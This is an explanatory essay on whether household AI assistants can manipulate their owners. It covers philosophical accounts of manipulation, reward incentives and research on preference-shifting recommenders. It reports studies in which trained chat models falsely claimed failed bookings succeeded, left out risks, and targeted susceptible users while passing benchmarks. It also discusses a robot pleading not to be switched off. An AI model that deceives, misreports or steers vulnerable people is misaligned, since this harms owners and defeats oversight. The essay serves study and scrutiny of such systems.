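# Whether a household robot or AI assistant can manipulate its owner

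## What it means for a household assistant to manipulate its owner

A household assistant is an AI system, such as a smart speaker, chatbot or robot, that answers questions, runs errands and in some homes keeps someone company. All of this involves steering, which means pushing a person towards a particular belief or choice, by fair or unfair means. An assistant that recommends a plumber steers its owner towards that plumber, and most owners would think it useless if it refused to. Manipulation is steering that bypasses or impairs the owner's reasoning. Philosophers and computer scientists roughly agree on that definition but disagree about where manipulation begins. This matters in practice because experimenters who define manipulation differently measure different things.

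### The owner, the provider and the coffee order

The owner is the person the assistant serves, whoever paid for it. The provider is the company that builds or runs the assistant, and it can usually change the assistant's behaviour after the sale. Advertisers and sellers pay the provider for attention or orders. Other people in the house can also have interests that differ from the owner's. A daughter who buys a robot for her father may set it to press him to take his pills, and a partner who holds the account may see what the owner asks it.

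Most of the worry is about the provider. HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, an entry in a catalogue of values for human–robot interaction, reports a common concern that robots may promote products or behaviour that serve the company that made them, and that children and older people are less likely to notice. In *Robots can be companions, caregivers, collaborators — and social influencers* (2021), the roboticist Shane Saunderson writes of robots that enact the will of an "unseen owner", meaning whoever controls the technology. He wants explicit answers about who sets a robot's mandate, its objectives, the methods it may use and the data it can access. An owner can ask the provider these questions before using the robot.

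The devices differ a good deal in what they can do. Smart speakers began as voice controls for music, timers and lights. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a version of its assistant that runs on large language models (the software behind chatbots), and said it could hold a conversation, order groceries and book services. ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older people, starts conversations unprompted and reminds its owner about medicines. Robot vacuum cleaners map rooms and clean floors. Humanoid robots for the home are newer and less proven. 1X opened orders for one called NEO in October 2025, planned deliveries for 2026, and said remote human operators would help with chores the robot could not yet do alone. For manipulation, physical ability matters less than persuasive speech combined with permission to spend money, and a smart speaker can have both.

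When an owner says "order more coffee" without naming a brand, size, shop or price, the assistant has to choose them. These choices are defaults, which apply unless the owner chooses otherwise. If the provider earns a commission on one brand, the default may steer the owner towards it. The assistant can also use persuasion, by arguing for that brand before placing the order. Dependence works more slowly. After a year in which the assistant has done all the shopping and chatted pleasantly every morning, the owner may no longer know what coffee costs elsewhere, and may find it tiresome or even awkward to overrule the assistant. Dependence influences purchases indirectly, by making the owner less likely to resist defaults and persuasion.

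These three routes loosely match some of the mechanisms that El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) list for text-based systems in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They argue that such systems carry a new kind of risk because they can adjust their tactics to each reply, can influence people in small, hardly noticeable steps over long use, and have most of their exchanges without human review. Their risk scale has deception and tactics such as gaslighting (making people doubt their own sense of reality) at the top, default rules, rapport and human-like traits in the middle, and personalisation at the bottom, though they say the ordering is inexact. In a household, defaults may belong higher on the scale, since an assistant with a payment card can turn a default into a purchase without the owner doing anything further.

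### Persuasion, nudging, deception and coercion

El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion as changing what people believe, prefer or do by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An assistant persuades rationally if it tells the owner that the price of their usual coffee rose by a fifth last week and that another roaster sells the same beans for less, provided that both statements are true. The owner must also be able to follow the argument. On their view, jargon that the owner cannot understand counts as manipulation disguised as reasoning. Rational persuasion can involve feelings, since a relevant emotion can be part of good deliberation.

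A nudge is a deliberate, gentle change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option available and prices unchanged. An assistant nudges its owner when it reads out three coffees with the best value first. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), surveys the unresolved dispute over whether nudges manipulate. Defenders of nudging argue that something has to come first on any list. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping one another, but this does not entitle a man to shove a rival out of the door on the way to a job interview they both want. Likewise, a provider cannot justify its choice of default coffee merely by saying that some coffee had to be the default.

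Deception means deliberately making someone believe something that the deceiver thinks is false. An assistant would deceive its owner, for example, by saying that the usual coffee is out of stock when it knows the shop has plenty. True statements can also mislead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep another person off a plane by talking about real recent crashes.

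Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. The victim still reasons well but has a bad set of choices. An assistant that kept the front door locked until the owner approved an order would be coercing the owner. That example is far-fetched, but Carroll and colleagues describe a milder form, in which a system can exert coercive power by hiding options from people who rely on it for all the options they see. A housebound owner who shops only by voice is close to that position.

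El-Sayed and colleagues describe manipulation as exploiting someone's biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the quality or independence of that person's decisions. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They also concede that manipulation is hard to separate from rational persuasion in practice, because a fitness coach may cite sound evidence and shame a client's body in the same session.

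### Three accounts of manipulation

That kind of definition leaves open what goes wrong in the manipulated person's decision. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, say the problem is concealment. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. They consider harm to autonomy, a person's control over his or her own decisions, more serious than lost money. Their account fits the coffee default well, because the owner sees the coffee arrive but sees no sign of the commission.

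Defining manipulation as hidden influence fits other cases badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which people ordinarily call manipulative and which are hard to miss. Carroll and colleagues defend the definition, arguing that a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. These two categories don't seem to cover every case, because an owner who gives in to the fourth prompt of the evening has neither accepted a reason nor run out of acceptable options. Some philosophers weaken the definition so that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. This still fails as a general definition, since everybody knows what a teenager nagging for a phone wants. But it fits commercial assistants better, because their providers may have aims that the owner never hears about.

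A definition of manipulation must also settle how much the assistant has to hide. Few people know how recommendation algorithms work, and if that were enough, almost every algorithmic recommendation would count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues find no answer that holds in every setting. In a household, the hidden fact that matters is probably the one that would change how much the owner trusts the suggestion, which will often be who gets paid.

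Noggle's account focuses on the state in which influence leaves a person. In a 1996 paper, he defined manipulative action as the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. An assistant that dwells on the embarrassment of running out of coffee in front of guests, when the owner expects no guests, manipulates in this sense even if it first discloses its commission. Noggle's critics say that charm, nagging and emotional blackmail need not leave anyone with a faulty belief or feeling. In 2025 he answered that such pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake, so all manipulation consists in inducing mistakes. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen has questioned whether pressure works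 that way, and Noggle leaves the matter open in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be hidden or overt, and that its distinguishing feature is that the manipulator does not care whether the influence reveals reasons to the person being influenced. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he changes the term to indifference, because "carelessness" suggested laziness and manipulators may plot with great care. His example there is that people who share fake news often choose an item to show which group they belong to, rather than to give anyone a reason. An assistant's pitch for a coffee would count as manipulation if the provider chose the wording only because it sells, and would have chosen the same wording for worse coffee. The account covers both hidden commissions and open nagging,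 but it also covers a great deal of ordinary marketing, so an owner who accepts it should expect to find manipulation in many places where it does little damage.

None of the three definitions is generally accepted, and some philosophers doubt that any definition will be. Cohen treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with clear cases at one end and no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill's advice is more useful to the owner of a household assistant. She suggests identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that kind is a problem.

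The definition matters, though, when reading experiments. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation by the damage to a person's reasoning and counts manipulative cues in what the model writes. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami et al., 2026) defines it as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and tests disclosure as a remedy. Suppose an assistant lists only true merits of the coffee that pays a commission and doesn't mention the commission. This is clearly manipulation under the second definition, but a count of cues could miss it unless one-sided truth was included as a cue.

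### Whether a machine without intentions can manipulate

These accounts were developed with human manipulators in mind. Susser and colleagues speak of intentional influence, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes Noggle's account as centred on the influencer. In Noggle's original version, manipulation depends on whether the manipulator regards the induced belief or emotion as faulty, and software may not have attitudes of any kind. Other philosophers use an objective standard, on which a false belief is faulty whatever the influencer thinks of it. That standard can be applied to machines with little difficulty.

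There is often no need to ask whether the assistant has intentions, because the people behind it do. If the provider's staff made the more expensive coffee the default to earn the commission, the assistant is their instrument. Saunderson's warning against making machines the scapegoat for human decisions applies here. Carroll and colleagues study the harder case, in which nobody at the company asked for manipulation. A model may have learned to manipulate from human writing, which contains many examples, or from feedback such as clicks and approval, if manipulation increases them.

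To deal with that situation, they separate incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the reward it receives in training. An incentive isn't necessary for manipulation, since a system could stumble into manipulating people by chance, and it isn't sufficient, since a system may never learn to exploit it. Intent, in their sense, doesn't require a human-like mind. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand the system as planning or reasoning about how the behaviour serves some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Harm is how much worse off the influence leaves them.

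Of the four, intent looks the least promising for a machine, yet there are ways to test for it. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal that an agent is, roughly, a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. In the coffee example, a tester would give the assistant the goal of earning commission, record which brand it recommends, move the commission to another brand, and record again. If the assistant keeps switching to the brand that pays commission through several such changes, while price and quality stay the same, chance is a poor explanation. For most practical purposes, that pattern is enough to count as intent, whatever is happening inside the assistant. However, only the provider can easily run the test, and Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent or on how much of it should count.

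Covertness is also hard to measure. Researchers can ask owners whether they noticed the assistant steering them, but people misjudge how these systems work, and being asked encourages them to say yes.

Klenk's account allows a machine to manipulate people without intending anything. In *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online*, he argues that the software which arranges social media feeds manipulates its users because it does not intend its influence to reveal their reasons. Any machine without intentions meets that condition, including a whistling kettle that gets people out of their chairs. The sensible way to exclude the kettle is to ask why the designers chose, or the training process produced, that form of influence. Kettles are made to whistle because people want to know that the water has boiled, so the whistle is not manipulative.

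### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Suppose the more expensive coffee turns out to be delicious and the owner is glad of it. El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm applies here. Process harm lies in how the influence works, when it bypasses or overrides someone's reasoning. Outcome harm is what follows, such as lost money or an injury. On their view, manipulation always involves process harm but may not lead to outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, as when sound advice to eat more healthily leads someone into an eating disorder.

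Cohen thinks manipulation is not typically bad, since small, kind manipulations ease much of social life. The more common view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the wrong. The entry gives the example of a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her own decision to leave an abusive partner. This seems justified on balance, though it would have been better to help her some other way. An assistant that shames its owner into taking a walk raises the same problem. It matters whether the owner asked for that treatment, because people sign up for coaching that pressures them, and Carroll and colleagues accept that a person can meaningfully consent to influence.

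Outcome harm has to be judged against an alternative. Under one proposal that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. An owner whose assistant orders a more expensive coffee might otherwise have had last month's brand, the cheapest one, or whatever he would have picked off a shelf himself, and each gives a different loss. Anyone who reports a harm from an assistant should therefore state which baseline they used. The loss per order may be pennies, but Akbulut and colleagues observe that harm too small to matter to one person can add up across a society. Small losses can likewise add up across a provider's customers.

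Akbulut and colleagues use propensity, or how often a system uses manipulative tactics, as a proxy for process harm. Their proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, or how far the influence changes what people believe or do. They call it "persuasive" efficacy because it also includes changes caused by honest arguments. They found that a model's rate of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so neither measurement can be reliably inferred from the other. Their participants were recruited from crowd-working platforms and chatted with a model in text, rather than being owners with a device at home. European Union law sets a higher bar than either measurement, since its ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm or the likelihood of it.

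### Six questions and four cases

An owner, or someone judging on an owner's behalf, can get a long way without settling the philosophy:

1. Who gains if the owner goes along, and could the owner easily find that out?
2. Would the influence work just as well if there were no good reason to go along?
3. Does it depend on a false belief, a misplaced worry or a feeling that does not fit the facts?
4. Can the owner say no once, at little cost, and hear no more about it?
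5. Did the owner ask for this kind of influence?
6. Is the owner worse off, and compared with what?

The table applies each account to four cases and gives the resulting verdicts. The philosophers themselves did not discuss these devices.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill reminder | No | No | No |
| Dearer coffee as unannounced default | Yes | Only if the owner wrongly assumes a neutral choice | Yes |
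| Labelled advertisement | Mostly no | Depends on the content | Often yes |
| Robot that begs not to be switched off | Not the plea, perhaps the motive | Yes, if the robot feels nothing | Yes, if the plea is there to prolong use |

An ordinary pill reminder is not manipulative under any of the accounts. The owner has a reason to take the pill, and the reminder exists to bring that reason to mind. Small changes can alter that verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an old example from medical ethics in which a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. A companion robot that looks sad when its owner skips a dose does much the same. Nothing is hidden and the pill may be the right one, but the owner is now acting to keep the robot from looking sad, so the answer to question 2 is worrying.

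The accounts also disagree, though less obviously, about the coffee default. It is the clearest case of manipulation on the hidden-influence account, and also on the indifference account, because the commission, rather than the owner's reasons, explains the choice of brand. Noggle's account requires a mistake, and an owner who never thinks about the brand may have no false belief. One could reply that he wrongly assumes the assistant chose with him in mind. Most owners probably do assume this, but an experimenter who wants to use Noggle's account has to ask them.

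With a labelled advertisement ("a message from a sponsor: this roaster has a sale on"), the owner knows that someone paid. If the sale is real, the advertisement is close to rational persuasion. Philosophers have argued for decades about advertising that conveys a mood instead of information. Michael Phillips, who reviewed a large body of the critics' evidence in 1997, concluded that it shows less power over consumers than their complaints suggest. From the label, the owner can learn who paid, but usually not why he got this advertisement on an evening when he sounded tired.

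Researchers have run experiments in which a robot begs volunteers not to switch it off. This is the hardest case for the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because begging is so open. A defender of that view would have to point to something behind the plea, such as a provider who profits when robots stay on. Noggle's account handles the case more directly, since the owner's pity or guilt does not fit the facts if the robot has nothing to lose. El-Sayed and colleagues state flatly that AI systems have no mental states or emotions, and therefore see a risk of deception whenever a system behaves as though it had them. A reader less certain about machine minds will find the case harder, because a robot that did stand to lose something would be giving its owner a reason to leave it on. If the actual reason is mundane, such as an unfinished software update, a plain sentence would convey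 it, and a designer who chose begging instead would need to justify that choice.

### Reading the numbers

It takes experiments to judge whether an assistant influences people's choices, and these report their results in a few standard forms. In an invented example, 200 owners tell their assistant to "order more coffee". For half of them, picked at random, the default is the more expensive brand. The other half are the control condition, the group that does not get the influence being tested, and their default is the cheaper brand. Of the first 100 owners, 50 end up with the more expensive coffee, compared with 30 of the 100 in the control group.

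Making the more expensive coffee the default raises purchases of it from 30 to 50 per hundred owners, an increase of 20 percentage points. The relative increase is 67 per cent, not 20 per cent.

An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. With the more expensive default, the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. In the control group they are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing 1 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of about 2.3, where 1 would mean no difference. The behaviour is only 1.67 times as likely with the default, not 2.3 times, because 50 owners is 1.67 times as many as 30. Odds ratios also don't show how common the behaviour is. If a default raised purchases from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100, the odds ratio would be similar, at about 2, but the difference would be only one percentage point.

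A confidence interval shows how precise an estimate is. For the 20-point difference, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 33 points. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true difference. An interval that includes zero (or 1, for an odds ratio) means that the data are compatible with no effect, but it does not show that there is none. Having more participants narrows the interval. With a thousand owners in each group and the same percentages, it would run from about 16 to 24 points.

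## Checking whether the system is rewarded for steering its owner

A provider chooses a score, such as completed orders or approving clicks, and trains a household assistant to raise it. Some ways of raising the score may involve steering the owner, and training can produce them without the provider designing them, so anyone judging an assistant should find out what its provider rewards.

### Russell's argument about clicks

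The best-known version of this worry comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he considers the software that selects posts on social media, which companies typically design to maximise the chance that a user clicks. Russell argues that this software does better by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict than by learning what each user likes and showing more of it. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the software gets more clicks if its users become more extreme. This can happen even if the software has no concept of politics, because training strengthens whatever pattern of posts brings in more clicks over time.

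Russell repeats the claim in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes that such algorithms "will" learn to manipulate people. He cites a magazine article he co-wrote. He is more careful about the consequences, saying only that the effect may be adding to polarisation.

The argument has a gap. Changing someone's tastes is a slow and uncertain way to get clicks, while a lurid headline gets one at once. If extreme posts attract clicks immediately, training will favour them even if they never change anybody, and an outside observer couldn't tell this apart from training that rewards changing people. A critic can accept that recommendations change people and still doubt that training rewarded the software for doing so.

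### The formal version, with coffee

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. Training searches for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon.

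The standard version has one fixed reward rule. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the person to the model. They write θ for everything in the person's mind that affects how he judges the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* can now change θ as well as the outside world. If the person rates each action as it happens, the total over *h* steps (leaving out the outside world) is

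R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θₕ, aₕ)

A system can raise this sum by serving the person well as he is or by first making him easier to serve, and gains from either count equally.

Suppose that when the owner says "order more coffee", the assistant now proposes a brand, which he can accept or refuse. He accepts coffee A 90 per cent of the time, and each acceptance earns the provider 1. Coffee B earns the provider 3, but at first he accepts it only 20 per cent of the time. Each offer of B raises that chance by 20 percentage points, up to 80 per cent. In this invented example, θ is his current chance of accepting B.

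| Order | Chance he accepts B | Expected earnings from B | Running total, B every time | Running total, A every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 80% | 2.4 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

An assistant that looks one order ahead offers A, because 0.9 beats 0.6. It makes the same choice every time, so the owner's taste never changes. An assistant that looks five orders ahead offers B every time, because that earns 8.4 in total, against 4.5 for A. B's total passes A's at the third order. Mixing the two coffees earns less than offering only B. For example, one order of A followed by four of B earns 6.9. The two assistants differ only in how far ahead they look.

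Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simplified case in which a person's preferences can change once and cannot change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than any policy could earn without it, then with a long enough horizon the best policy always causes the change. In the coffee example, the average reward is 2.4 per order after the change and 0.9 before it.

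### What learning systems did to simulated users

The arithmetic shows that steering can increase a system's reward. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) used a simulation to test whether a learning system would discover this by trial and error. The system was a recommender, which is software that selects or ranks items for a user by predicting the user's response. It recommended 30 political articles in a row to a simulated reader, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. The "strong left" reader, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance for either of the others. The simulation also included a polarising effect, based on research into social media, in which articles from the opposing side made a partisan reader more likely to click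 on articles from his own side later, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

The system learned to use this effect without being told about it. With left-wing readers, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session recommending left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which got few clicks but made the readers more partisan. It then switched to left-wing articles and got more clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing readers. It could not polarise centrists, so it recommended what they already liked.

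A much cruder policy, which recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the best one so far, earned about as much reward. But training produced the polarising strategy each time Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated it. A provider therefore can't assume that manipulation will appear only where it greatly increases reward. More encouragingly, giving up manipulation may sometimes reduce reward only slightly.

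Kasirzadeh and Evans close the gap in Russell's argument by defining when a system exploits user tampering. It does so if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't change people's preferences. A system that shows lurid headlines only to get the immediate click would behave the same way in both worlds, so it doesn't meet the definition. Like moving the commission from one coffee to another, this is a test for the provider to run, because it needs a simulated population of users.

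Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied preference shifts, which are changes in what people want caused by the system serving them. They simulated users whose tastes could drift and who chose more predictably with some tastes than with others. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' tastes away from where they started and made them more alike. It scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-term recommender that considered only the next choice. But when users' choices were valued by their original tastes, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the short-term one 1.99. The long-term recommender had kept people engaged with things that would have been worth nothing to them at the outset. The short-term recommender also shifted tastes, but less.

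In both simulations, the designers deliberately built in the weakness. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which the system would act on its incentive, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified. The results are good evidence that systems trained with ordinary methods will use a way of changing people if one exists, but they don't show how easily real owners change.

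The coffee assistant stayed honest because it looked only one step ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that this protection can fail even when the reward stays the same. In one test, an action lost half a point now and gained a full point at the next step. A learner rewarded only for the present step should avoid that action, and ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had happened to take the action earlier scored well when compared, so the procedure copied them. With large populations, learners rewarded only for the present step often took the action.

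Krueger and colleagues saw something similar in a simulated news recommender. The extra layer of selection made predictions accurate sooner, but it also moved users' interests further and faster. This greater change in interests appeared only among learners that were right more than 60 per cent of the time. At low accuracy, users' interests changed less with the extra layer. The researchers tried rotating learners among copies of the environment so that no learner benefited from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the recommender.

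The way a provider chooses between versions of a household assistant can favour one that slowly changes its owners, even if every version is trained only to get the next order. If the provider keeps whichever version sold the most over three months, that comparison is an outer layer of selection much like the one in these experiments.

### Language models trained on approval

An assistant that talks has many more ways to win approval than the systems in those simulations, which picked from a few kinds of item. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small chat model that had already been through safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The researchers trained it to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated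 ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

One of the four settings resembles a household errand. The model tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to rate the model lower if it admitted the failure. After training, it claimed the booking had gone through, tried to talk the user out of the trip, or kept asking for details without mentioning the error. In another setting, users wondered whether to try something risky, such as gambling, and the model learned to leave out the bad consequences. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

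Those runs assumed that every user would reward the bad behaviour, but the researchers dropped that assumption in a setting modelled on therapy. The model saw a short profile of each user, and the profiles of susceptible users suggested that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. When only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the profiles did not describe anyone as gullible. A household assistant with a year of conversations in its memory would have far more information about its owner than those profiles contained.

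Targeting of this kind is hard to catch by sampling. If an assistant mistreats one owner in 50, an auditor who reads one conversation from each of 50 randomly chosen owners has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Standard public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy) did not reveal the problem either, as the model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no differently from the original.

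The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding standard safety data, up to three quarters of the training material, improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful advice. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot. Williams and colleagues also had the model write out its reasoning before answering, but this was no use because the model almost always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

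This is the most worrying of the studies for anyone assessing a conversational assistant, but all its users were simulated, and the conversations ran to only one or two replies. Training over longer exchanges proved too unstable to show any additional effect. The researchers found the same pattern in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. They defend the use of simulated users by arguing that only a small minority of real people would need to reward bad behaviour to produce the same result. They also cite Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who studied human raters and found that training on human feedback can make a model better at misleading them.

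### Changing the reward

A provider that wants to remove the incentive can shorten the horizon. This works in the coffee example, but it addresses only slow manipulation, not the quick kind. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gains a click today but loses trust later. That loss affects the system's reward only if later clicks count, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. An assistant rewarded only for the next order would likewise have an incentive to announce that an offer ends tonight.

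The provider can instead keep the long horizon and subtract a penalty for changing the owner's preferences. Offering B five times raises the owner's acceptance from 0.2 to 0.8, a shift of 0.6. If the penalty has weight *w*, B is worth 8.4 − 0.6*w* and A is still worth 4.5, so A is worth more only when *w* exceeds 6.5. With a weight of 5, B is worth 5.4 and the assistant still chooses it. A provider could then truthfully say that it penalises preference shifts, even though the penalty has not changed what its assistant does.

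Carroll and colleagues tried a penalty in their 2022 simulation. The long-term recommender's score, measured against users' original tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which they call a slight loss, though a provider might disagree. Real providers can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past offers and choices. A recommender trained on that model's simulated users did nearly as well. The method still requires an assumption about how people's choices reflect their tastes, and the researchers expect real users to be more complicated than the simulated ones.

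Path-specific objectives, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoid the need to set a weight. They reward only those effects that reach the score by an approved route. In the coffee example, the provider would score each offer of B as though the earlier offers had left the owner's acceptance at 20 per cent. Five offers of B would then count for 3.0, and A would win with 4.5. But it is hard to know what the owner would have wanted without the system's influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, for a related proposal, that if a user becomes interested in politics of his own accord, a system that relies on an old model of his tastes will keep showing him very little of it.

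Russell proposes a more ambitious remedy, the assistance game, in which the machine's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences. It starts out uncertain what they are and has to learn them from the person's behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* explains that, under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to resist being switched off and will generally defer to correction. A coffee assistant built this way would ignore the commission, which may be the biggest obstacle to bringing it to market. It would also have trouble with an owner who accepts B after a month of prompting, because his behaviour is now evidence that he prefers B. Russell lists the malleability of human preferences among the open problems.

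### The missing baseline

Penalties and path-specific objectives both compare the owner with some version of him that the assistant has not influenced. The main objection to them is that there is no neutral way to choose that version. The same numbers in the coffee table could describe an owner who gradually discovers that B is the better coffee, which most people would call learning. Carroll and colleagues say that in their own examples, too, the same mathematics can describe objectionable or welcome influence, depending on the story attached to it.

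In one of those examples, a man called Bob wants a system never to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them anyway, he comes to believe them and wants to see them all the time. No policy satisfies both versions of Bob, so the designers have to decide which version's judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and find fault with each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
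|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping him improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided his development stays natural | May permit hardly any action |
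| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Allows quick influence and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward. They liken the standard training of chatbots on human ratings to final reward, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Rewarding a system for serving the person's initial wishes isn't a safe alternative. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

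Their 2022 simulation used random recommendations to represent having no recommender. In the coffee example, an assistant that chose between A and B by tossing a coin would raise the owner's acceptance of B from 20 to about 66 per cent over five orders. Three quarters of the shift caused by the profit-seeking assistant would therefore count as natural against that baseline, but none of it would if the baseline were the owner's original taste. Having no assistant isn't neutral in a real household either, because the owner would be in a supermarket, choosing from shelves that someone else had arranged for profit.

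The objection is strongest against attempts to limit slow changes in taste. It doesn't excuse the model that lied about a booking, because hardly any version of the user would approve of missing the trip. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic for a similar reason, observing that people usually help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences should take priority.

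### What is known about deployed systems

Some companies already use training methods that could reward a system for steering its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to build reinforcement learning into their systems, and Williams and colleagues cite documented cases of companies that deploy a chatbot, collect users' reactions and retrain it. It is much less clear whether any deployed system has learned to change its users because training rewarded the change. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice. Experiments on real feeds can show that recommendations affect people, but not, by themselves, that training rewarded the effect. None of the simulations described here involved a household assistant.

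An incentive to steer is therefore only a reason to examine an assistant more closely. The provider has most of the relevant evidence, including the reward, the training conversations and the records of which versions it kept.

### What to ask the provider

These questions concern the training objective, and a provider should be able to answer them without publishing its code.

1. What raises the assistant's score in training? Purchases, commission, time spent talking, subscription renewals and thumbs-up ratings each create a different temptation. "User satisfaction" is not a sufficient answer until the provider explains how it measures satisfaction.
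2. Over what period does the score count, and over what period does the company compare versions before choosing one to release? The second period can matter even if the first is a single reply.
3. Do owners' reactions feed back into training, and can the model see the owner's history or profile when it earns those reactions? If so, it could learn to treat susceptible owners differently.
4. Can the owner and the raters see what the assistant actually did? If nobody can see a failed booking, training may reward a false report of success.
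5. Has the provider tested whether the assistant would behave differently if its suggestions could not change what people want, or if the commission moved to another product?
6. If there is a penalty for changing owners' preferences, what baseline does it use, and did the penalty change any of the assistant's choices?
7. Did the provider examine conversations from the training data itself, and did it report results separately for owners who are old, isolated or unusually trusting? An average over all owners can hide serious harm to a few.
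8. After the provider trained a bad behaviour away, what did the assistant start doing instead?

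## Checking what the assistant chooses when the owner says nothing

An owner can see which defaults an assistant applies to an instruction such as "order more coffee", even though he can't see how the provider trained it. Other defaults may never come up in conversation, such as whether the provider keeps what the owner says or when a subscription renews.

### Listing the defaults and changing one

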